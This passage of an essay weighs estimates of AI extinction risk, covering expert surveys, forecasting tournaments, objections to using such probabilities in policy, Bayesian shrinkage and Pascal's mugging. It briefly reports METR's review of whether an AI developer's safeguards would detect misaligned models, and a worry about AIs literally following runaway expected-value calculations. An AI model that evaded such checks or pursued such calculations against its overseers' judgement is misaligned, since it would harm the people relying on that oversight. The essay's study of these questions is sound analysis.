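The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, from any cause, at 15% if AI progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, but the survivors could rebuild. A calculation about the far future therefore can't use the 10% estimate as a probability of extinction.

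The panel also considered good outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that members thought rapid progress could raise life expectancy by ten years, far less than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation. If the average person's remaining 40 years became 50, Bostrom's simple test would allow a 20% risk of extinction instead of 97%. The typical forecast of ten years suggests that few panel members would expect success to add centuries of life, though it doesn't rule out a small chance of that.

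In the largest survey with published estimates of extinction risk, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Weighting every respondent equally gives an estimate of 16%, and anyone who doubts the highest answers should use a lower one.

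AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gives good reasons in its *FAQ* to think that the 5% median didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to reply. About 15% of invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI.

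More seriously, the answers are inconsistent. Another random group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. AI Impacts also suspects that many respondents were thinking of disempowerment or other terrible outcomes rather than literal extinction.

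The format of a question can affect estimates even more. In an experiment that AI Impacts describes, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall from 5% to one in 20 million would reduce the expected deaths among eight billion people from 400 million to 400. AI Impacts replies that only one experiment has found such an effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than other researchers. Still, most people have little practice distinguishing a probability of one in a hundred from one in a million.

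The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the researchers' question. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Kauk put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree much more closely than human experts do, but their answers don't provide an independent check. Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written, including the published surveys.

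### How the forecasters have done so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for several months and could win money for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

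The two groups were further apart on AI. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100. Extinction here includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Individual estimates differed even more than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of all participants' estimates of AI extinction risk ran from about one in a million to 37%. Few people changed their minds. The institute tried again in 2023 with small groups chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 of 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics.

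Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 and shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

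The evidence doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. AI improving faster than forecast is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner, but being right about capabilities doesn't guarantee being right about what powerful systems will do.

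Forecasters have since revised their expectations, though perhaps not by enough. In April and May 2026, the expert panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

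As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. AI therefore seems unlikely to be only a capable assistant in 2030, and the panel's higher estimates deserve more weight than its lower ones. But the rapid scenario also requires AI to master physical work, and success in mathematics and programming doesn't show that it will.

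Some evidence about risk comes from examining AI systems themselves. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the risk may rise as the models improve. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

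### Whether these numbers can guide policy

In September 2026 a leading Anthropic safety researcher wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Shendruk (2026) replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure sounds scientific but is not based on any data.

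The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can count similar past events, as an insurer counts car accidents, or calculate from a tested theory, as an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. Personal judgement can be useful if the forecaster has a good record, but nobody can build up a record on events that have never happened. Extinction would allow only one trial, and even with repeatable events, a record would take a long time to build. A run of 300 trials without a catastrophe would be fairly strong evidence against a 1% risk per trial, because such a run would have only a 5% chance at that risk. At a 0.1% risk, the chance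 would be 74%, so the run would be little evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that a probability based on an expert's intuition gives them very little to examine.

AI Impacts replies that policymakers have to guess about the future in any case. A government that lets a technology develop freely is betting that the danger is small, even if nobody writes down a probability. The group agrees that its respondents' forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they at least disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that 1% and 10% are ordinary probabilities, unlike the minute ones in Pascalian arguments; about 1% of people, for example, have red hair. Engineers who work on batteries or malaria vaccines would be astonished to be asked whether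 their product might kill everyone, so it is informative that many AI researchers say theirs might.

How much an expert warning should raise the estimated probability of extinction depends on how often such warnings are wrong. Suppose one new technology in 10,000 would cause human extinction. If experts are ten times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it is not, a warning raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.1%. If they are 1,000 times as likely, it rises to about 9%. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, because no technology has yet caused human extinction.

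Whether a policymaker needs an exact probability depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the measure saves an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people alive, and if the risk is 10%, it saves 80 million. If the same money could save 100,000 lives elsewhere, the measure is worthwhile at either probability, and people who disagree about the risk can still agree to adopt it. But if the measure would cost as much as saving ten million lives, it is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1.25%. The tournament's AI experts, at 3%, would then support it, and the superforecasters, at 0.38%, would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against expensive measures like this one. Even so, people can favour drastic action without agreeing on a probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm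 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet. They think it could transform society but expect this to take decades, because businesses and institutions have to find uses for a new method, test it and reorganise their work around it. During that time, they argue, people can keep control through familiar means such as audits, security measures and limits on what a system may do. They therefore recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to absorb many kinds of harm, including unpredicted ones. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because this would concentrate power and create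 single points of failure.

The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute the view that AI is a normal technology, because that view is mainly about how quickly people put AI to use and whether they keep control of it. But the progress does make the view riskier to rely on, since AI development depends less on the rest of the economy when AI does much of the research on its own successors. The two sides also disagree about whether a policy such as restricting the most powerful models makes extreme outcomes more or less likely. Releasing those models openly might be reckless if superintelligence is near, but restricting them might do more harm if AI is a normal technology.

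### Shrinking an unreliable estimate

An unreliable estimate can still be useful if it gets less weight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained how to do this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). Before reading an estimate of how much good a project does, a person already has some idea of how much good such projects usually do. This starting belief is called a prior. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

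(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the mean of the prior, s its standard deviation, x the new estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. The adjusted estimate is a weighted average, and the less precise number gets less weight.

Suppose projects usually have a value of about 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project has a value of 1,000, with an error of 1,000. The formula gives

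(1/1² + 1,000/1,000²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/1,000²) = 1.001 ÷ 1.000001 ≈ 1.001

So the very large estimate raises the expected value by only 0.1%. If the error is always as large as the estimate, a larger estimate can have less effect. An estimate of 2 gives an adjusted value of 1.2, an estimate of 10 gives 1.09, and an estimate of 100 gives 1.01. No estimate of this kind can raise the adjusted value above about 1.21.

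If this were the right method for estimates of the far future, most of the astronomical numbers would have almost no influence. But that result depends on the prior being a bell curve. Under that prior, a project worth 1,000 lies 999 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible, so the formula treats nearly all of the estimate as error.

Suppose instead that the chance of a project being worth at least v is 1/v, for any v of 1 or more. Half of all projects are then worth at least 2, and one in 1,000 is worth at least 1,000. This prior is heavy-tailed, meaning very large values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. The adjusted values for an estimate of 1,000 are as follows.

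| Standard deviation of the error | Bell-curve prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | about 9 |
| 100 | 1.10 | about 980 |

If an estimate of 1,000 has a standard error of 100, an ordinary project could receive that estimate only through an error of ten standard deviations. Under the heavy-tailed prior, such an error is far less likely than finding one of the rare projects that really are worth about 1,000. If the standard error is 1,000, the adjusted estimate is 99% lower than the original, even with the heavy-tailed prior.

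Global health provides some evidence for heavy tails. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) describes programmes whose estimated benefits range from 0.02 to 300 years of healthy life per $1,000, with a median of 5. By these estimates, the best programme does 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, although some of that range must be error. Nobody has comparable measurements for projects that aim to prevent extinction. A person who wants to fund AI safety should therefore discount the estimates considerably, but the mathematics doesn't justify discounting them to almost nothing.

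### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Choosing which estimates to act on introduces another error. Suppose ten projects are each worth 1, and the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.5. With 100 projects, it will average about 3.5. A funder who always picks the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, although no single estimate is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

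The curse favours speculative projects. If a well-studied project and a speculative one are both worth 1, but their estimates have errors of 0.1 and 10 respectively, the speculative project looks better half the time, and when it does, its estimate averages about 9. Someone who compares many causes and chooses AI because its estimated value is by far the largest should expect that estimate to be too high.

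*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* goes further, claiming that under fairly reasonable assumptions, always choosing non-speculative projects leads to better results than sometimes choosing a speculative one, however much better the speculative one looks. This can be true with a bell-curve prior, but it isn't true in general. With that prior, if the error in a large estimate is always as large as the estimate, a well-measured project worth 1.3 beats every speculative rival, because none of them can have an adjusted value above 1.21. But with the heavy-tailed prior and an error of 100, a funder who ignored an estimate of 1,000 would give up about 980.

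Shrinking estimates toward a prior also corrects for the optimizer's curse. If the prior and the size of the errors are right, a funder who adjusts every estimate before comparing them will not be disappointed on average. For AI, however, both the prior and the size of the errors are guesses. A funder can test whether a speculative project still looks better than the alternatives under several reasonable priors, and should be suspicious if it does so under only one.

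### When reasons point both ways

The uncertainty discussed so far is about the size of a benefit. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers cases where we don't know whether an action will do more good than harm overall.

Almost any action affects the far future in ways nobody can predict. Stopping to talk to a stranger may delay the stranger's journey home and change which child they conceive. That child's descendants might include a great scientist or a tyrant. Greaves thinks such cases shouldn't trouble us, because we have no more reason to expect the tyrant if we stop than if we walk on. The possibilities cancel out, so we can judge the action by its foreseeable effects.

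The possible good and bad effects of an action don't cancel out when there are specific reasons to expect each and no clear way to weigh them. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may lower the risk of catastrophe. It may also make the systems more profitable, which attracts investment and leaves less time for further safety work. The two effects have separate causes and evidence, so they need not be equal. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and it affects ordinary charity too. Bed nets save children's lives, but they also change population and economic growth, which could be good or bad for later generations.

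One response is to give up single probabilities and use a range. In the three-outcome example at the start, moving probability from the mundane outcome to utopia gains 9,999 for each unit of probability. Suppose the evidence about an AI safety programme is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.05 percentage points of that probability to a gain of 0.1 points. The programme's expected value then lies between about −5 and +10. The alternative is a hospital project that gains 0.98 and, for simplicity, has no effect on the long-run probabilities. The choice now depends on how one deals with the range:

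- Someone who prefers an option only if it is better at every probability in the range cannot rank the two, and may choose either.
- Someone who judges each option by its lowest expected value chooses the hospital, because 0.98 is better than −5.
- Someone who takes the middle of the range values the programme at about 2.5 and chooses it, but has in effect gone back to a single probability.

If the evidence showed that the programme would gain between 0.02 and 0.1 points, its value would lie between 2 and 10, and all three people would choose it. A wide range is therefore a problem only when it includes both gains and losses, or when the alternative's value lies inside it.

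The philosopher Adam Elga uses a pair of bets to argue against using ranges of probabilities. The first bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Together they pay $5 whatever happens. But if the event's probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet on its own might have a positive or a negative expected value. Someone who prefers an option only if it is better across the whole range may therefore turn down both bets, one after the other, which looks irrational. A defender of ranges can reply that a person who knows both offers are coming should evaluate them together, and so accept both. In real choices about AI, however, people seldom know which offers will come later.

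Single probabilities avoid Elga's problem, but they can make a decision depend on small differences in those probabilities. If the programme is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of utopia by 0.1 percentage points, its expected value is zero. If the probability of an increase is 55% instead, the expected value is about +1, slightly more than the hospital's, but hardly anyone could give a reason for choosing 55% over 50%.

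### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of possible outcomes, and any list we make today will be incomplete. People in 1900 could not have assigned a probability to an accident with engineered viruses or to a misaligned AI, because they had not thought of either. DiGiovanni argues in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025) that this incompleteness makes the problem of cluelessness much worse for people who want to do the most good for everyone over the whole future.

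A small amount of unawareness can reverse a result. Suppose the possibilities we have thought of have a combined probability of 95%, and an AI safety programme has an expected benefit of 10 if one of them is correct. Those possibilities contribute 9.5 to the programme's expected value. If the programme does more than 190 of harm on average in the remaining 5%, which covers everything we have not thought of, its total expected value is negative. If utopia has a value of 10,000, a harm of 190 is equivalent to lowering the chance of utopia by only 1.9 percentage points in those cases.

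DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel the way they do in the case of the stranger, because the possibilities we notice are not a random sample. We notice the effects that existing theories and the people around us lead us to look for. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all long-run consequences may give us no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

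A common response is to choose actions that will help later, better-informed people, such as delaying irreversible decisions. DiGiovanni answers that delay has unforeseen effects of its own and may give power to people who use it badly. That is possible, but the mere possibility of unknown harm counts equally against every option, including doing nothing. A claim that delay is worse than the alternatives therefore needs some evidence that it is more likely to cause such harm.

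The difficulty is smaller for someone who cares only about people alive today. They can ignore unforeseen effects a million years from now, and within a few decades people can observe many of the results and correct their mistakes. But no one could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, so even this calculation depends on the probability of extinction, which no one has been able to estimate reliably.

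## Pascal's mugging and the difference one choice makes

If nobody can check a probability, someone can exploit a person who relies on expected value by promising a prize so large that even a minute chance of it outweighs what they are asked to give up. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Critics of AI risk work often say that the people doing it have fallen for this.

### How the promise outruns doubt

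*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with twice its contents. Pascal refuses. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, Pascal says one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money and finds a promise less believable the larger it is.

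The mugger then claims he can use magic to give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that this is true and that the mugger would keep whatever promise he made. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values happy days in proportion to their number. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

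Pascal made an avoidable mistake when he assigned the same probability to every possible promise before hearing the promise. He could have said that bigger promises are less believable, as he did with money. But this would have protected him only if the probability fell at least as fast as the reward rose. If a promise of N days has a probability of 1/N, it is worth one day in expectation, however large N is. If the probability is 1/√N, a promise of 10¹⁶ days is worth 10⁸ days, and a bigger promise is worth even more.

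Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who named the problem, gave a reason to think that belief may not fall fast enough. In his *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our world to kill a vast number of simulated people. The number is far larger than 3 raised to the power of 3, raised to the power of 3, and so on through more than seven trillion levels. Nobody could write it out in full, even using every atom in the universe, but a very short program could compute it.

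One formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, so twenty extra bits make a claim about a million times less likely. But a few extra bits can turn a large number into a vastly larger one, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are too few to cause the real problem, since a sensible person could put the probability that the magician delivers them below 10⁻¹⁸. The real problem arises even without a mugger, when someone adds up an action's expected value over every describable hypothesis. Ever more extravagant hypotheses contribute ever larger amounts, so the total never settles on a value. Yudkowsky's original worry was about an AI that followed such a calculation literally, where a person would dismiss it.

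Pascal's wager offers an infinite prize, and The Philosophers' Magazine explains that any chance of winning such a prize, however small, has infinite expected value. This makes the wager easier to resist than the mugging, where the prize is finite. Rival gods might offer infinite rewards too, and expected value can't rank one infinity above another. Even tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is infinite. In the mugging, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay cuts the expected gain from 99 days to 49.5. The mugger might also do the opposite of what he promises, but this cancels the offer only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁷ between them changes the expected gain by ten days.

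Pascal could try to allow for his own errors. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend points out that nobody can reliably tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Suppose half of all muggers have the first probability of being honest and half have the second, and Pascal's guesses about which kind he has met are worthless. The average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If a mugger seems to be the more honest kind, an offer of 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days looks worth 1.5 days but is really worth only 0.75, so Pascal should refuse. A mugger who seems to be the less honest kind has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the deal look equally good. That offer is really worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should pay him, even though he seems less trustworthy. Allowing for error changes how large a promise has to be before Pascal should pay, but he should still pay if the promise is large enough.

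### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested solving the problem by lowering the probability of the mugger's claim in proportion to the number of people at stake. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, a person should therefore assume that their chance of being in it is about 1/N. The expected number of lives saved is then about N × 1/N = 1, whatever number the mugger names.

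Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Under it, a mugger can improve his offer only by producing evidence, because claiming to save more people makes his story proportionally less likely. If he does something a billion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false, the probability rises to 10⁹/N, and paying him saves a billion lives in expectation.

But the penalty makes some truths impossible to learn. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Even after he tears open the sky and reveals the controls of the simulation, the victim can't believe him. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, and nobody could take in that much in a lifetime. A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The victim has to reject them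 solely because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, which would give everyone alive today enormous leverage over the future.

Numbers that fit inside the visible universe cause much less difficulty. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived so far. The initial probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁹, and about 230 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it. A glance around an ordinary room provides far more, because the later inhabitants of distant galaxies would see something else. So a person can accept the leverage penalty and still believe that people alive now could affect an astronomical future. But the room would look the same if humanity's future turned out to be small, so seeing it isn't evidence that the future will be large.

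The surviving principle is that a bigger promise should not get more weight unless the evidence for it is also better. Yudkowsky would combine the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. With the leverage penalty alone, promises to save one more person, two more, three more and so on would each add about one life to the sum, which would still grow without limit. He is not satisfied with the combination and considers the problem open. If the sky did open, he would pay the five dollars and conclude that his initial probability had been a mistake.

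### Baseline risk and the probability shift

Chappell (2026) complains in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that philosophers who dismiss AI risk seldom make clear whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. People who call concern about AI risk a Pascal's mugging often leave the same thing unclear.

A common answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that an AI catastrophe is far too probable for the charge to apply. In surveys, experts typically put the chance of one at a few per cent, while Pascal, in Bostrom's story, puts the chance that the magician will deliver on his promise at 10⁻¹⁶. Yudkowsky regrets that people now use the name for any charitable appeal with very high stakes, since the problem with the wager is its low probability, not its large prize.

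Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), replies that this answer relies on the wrong probability. What matters is how much your choice changes the probability of the bad outcome, not how likely that outcome is. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

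Thornley thinks work on AI safety passes this test, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. Being this close to a leader is weak evidence of influence, because billions of people are about equally close to the same few leaders and can't all have much effect on them.

Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, had earlier made a more careful argument, estimating each step. Someone might believe that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within a century, and that harder and earlier work has a 30% chance of solving the safety problem. They might also think that five suitable people, working for their whole careers, would contribute a hundredth of that 30%. The team would then shift the probability of a good outcome by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003,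 or 60 in a million for each member. At the time, five people would have increased the world's effort by a fifth. Many more people work on the problem now, so a newcomer should probably expect to make less difference.

Some readers of Thornley's essay replied that the dispute is usually about what governments should do, not individuals, and that if the risk is high, a whole society can probably reduce it by a noticeable amount. Thornley accepted this for governments. But a high risk isn't always reducible. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting Earth and nobody could deflect it, spending money on the attempt would achieve nothing. With AI, people choose what to build and governments can restrict those choices, so it would be surprising if no policy could lower a 10% risk by even one percentage point.

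### One risk at two scales

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a programme of research, testing and regulation would cut this to 9%. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives in expectation. Its chance of preventing extinction is one in 100, which is well within the range that governments plan for.

Now suppose the programme consists of 10,000 careers that contribute equally. Each career lowers the risk by one in a million and saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. Any one researcher will almost certainly make no difference. But if all 10,000 stayed away for that reason, they would together give up the 80 million expected lives.

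If a career costs $8 million in salary and support, it saves lives at $1,000 each, compared with about $5,000 for bed nets. The two would be equally good if the career lowered the risk by only 0.2 in a million, which amounts to 1,600 lives. That margin could easily disappear, because the ten-thousandth researcher may add much less than the hundredth, and some safety research may speed up dangerous development. Someone with a 55% chance of lowering the risk by two in a million, and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, lowers it on average by 0.2 in a million, which only just matches bed nets. These are good reasons to doubt a particular project, but a funder might have the same kind of doubts about medical research.

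A calculation for a whole society can still depend on a very small probability. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, particularly if AI brings fast growth and the planner discounts the future very little. The result then depends mostly on the size of the future, as in Pascal's mugging.

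### Votes, aircraft and asteroids

People regularly take precautions against risks of around one in a million, and hardly anyone thinks this is irrational. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes caused by such failures are much rarer. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and discuss them before take-off, although a single briefing has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a crash. Astronomers track large asteroids even though the chance of one devastating the planet this century is between about one in a million and one in ten million.

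Airlines make so many flights that their precautions almost certainly save some aircraft, and investigators can check which precautions work. Extinction from AI, by contrast, could happen only once, and thousands of safety researchers might all turn out to have made no difference.

An election is a closer comparison, because it too has a single result that one person is very unlikely to change. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated that an average American voter had a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In the states where a single vote mattered most, such as New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about one in 10 million. If the better candidate's victory was worth $100 to each of 300 million people, an average vote was worth $500 to the country in expectation and a vote in New Mexico $3,000,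 which is a good return on an hour's effort.

A larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but the result also affects more people. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Ord proves that in a simple election whose result isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The product of probability and stakes therefore stays roughly steady as the electorate grows. The leverage penalty has the same arithmetic, but in elections it follows from how voting works.

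Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, uses this comparison to defend careers spent on reducing existential risk. The comparison does show that a probability of one in a million is not disqualifying in itself. But someone might reasonably accept those odds for an hour spent voting and not for a career that takes decades. The evidence is also much weaker for AI. Gelman and colleagues could use polls and election forecasts, while the figure of one in a million for a safety career comes from dividing one guess by another.

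### When the mugger cites research

A mugger can also use a realistic story. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub hands a descendant of Pascal some papers on existential risk, including one that gives Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. The stranger says that a secret group is about to release a disease that will kill everyone, and that only the local brewery, which also develops vaccines, can stop it. The stranger adds that the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy the stranger a pint.

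Pascal thinks there is one chance in a billion that the plague is real, and one in a million that the pint would prevent it if so. Multiplying the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁵ by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected ten lives saved for £2. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the expected value to a tenth of a life. The stranger puts this at 200 days, but at the stranger's own figure of 20,000 days per life it is 2,000. Pascal buys the pint because it is still a bargain at that value.

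If Pascal counted only the eight billion people alive now, the pint would save 0.000008 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, that is worth four cents, which is less than the price of the beer, so he could keep it. The trick works only if he also counts the enormous number of people who might live later.

Balfour's mugger then says that every choice Pascal makes from now on will be a mugging. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy about to secure a peace treaty. If he goes to the other, he helps to keep it in business, and its bright orange packaging might one day provoke a leader into a rash decision. Pascal suggests that such possibilities balance out, and the mugger replies that they are unlikely to balance exactly. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ in probability would matter more than anything on Pascal's shopping list. The mugger is probably right, but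 as in Greaves's example of stopping to talk to a stranger, Pascal has no more reason to expect disaster from one choice than from the other.

### Which appeals to AI's stakes are muggings

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers that each have a tiny chance of success, and assumes that their expected values are equal. In one, a shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in exchange for pocket change. In the other, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children if someone gives her the same change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man but pay the warlord. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits our ordinary picture of the world, whereas magic would force us to abandon that picture. Kaczmarek argues that we may ignore an outcome if it could occur only on theories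 of the world that together deserve almost no belief.

An AI catastrophe isn't outlandish in this sense, because it requires no new laws of nature and many people who build AI systems take it seriously. But the brewery in Balfour's story requires no magic either, so we need some evidence that the action would make a difference, as well as a believable mechanism. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) says that before we let very large stakes sway us, we should have a lower bound on the probability that we can be confident in, and should search for other dangers with equal or greater expected harm.

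The table applies this to some of the examples so far. The donation has the same cost-effectiveness as the $8 million career.

| Appeal | Probability shift | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Is it a mugging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A society cuts a 10% AI risk to 9% | 10⁻² | 80 million | No |
| One person spends a career on that programme | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | No, if there is evidence for the shift |
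| A donor gives the programme $10,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 | No, if there is evidence for the shift |
| Pascal buys the pint | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 | Yes |
| Someone cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00000000008 | Yes, if only the size of the future supports it |

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom valued the reduction in risk in the last row at more than a billion billion lives. A commenter on Wiblin's essay pointed out that critics will keep talking about muggings as long as prominent researchers argue this way. Yudkowsky thinks such arguments are also unnecessary, because people living at such an important time should be able to find projects with a reasonable chance of making a difference.

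Caring about future generations doesn't turn a good argument into a Pascal's mugging. A government that can cut the risk by one percentage point already has a strong case for doing so based on its living citizens, and counting people who might be born later strengthens that case. The donor's chance of making a difference is only about one in 800 million, but the donation is a small part of a programme that could noticeably reduce the risk. The pint isn't part of any such programme, since even 10,000 people each buying the stranger a drink would have almost no chance of preventing a plague.

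## Arguments for and against giving tiny probabilities unlimited weight

Pascal could have kept his £2 by disputing the stranger's numbers, but it is harder to say what he should have done if the numbers were right. Fanaticism is the view that any chance above zero can outweigh a sure good if the prize is large enough. The opposing view is that some probabilities are so small that no prize can make up for them.

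### What a fanatic has to accept

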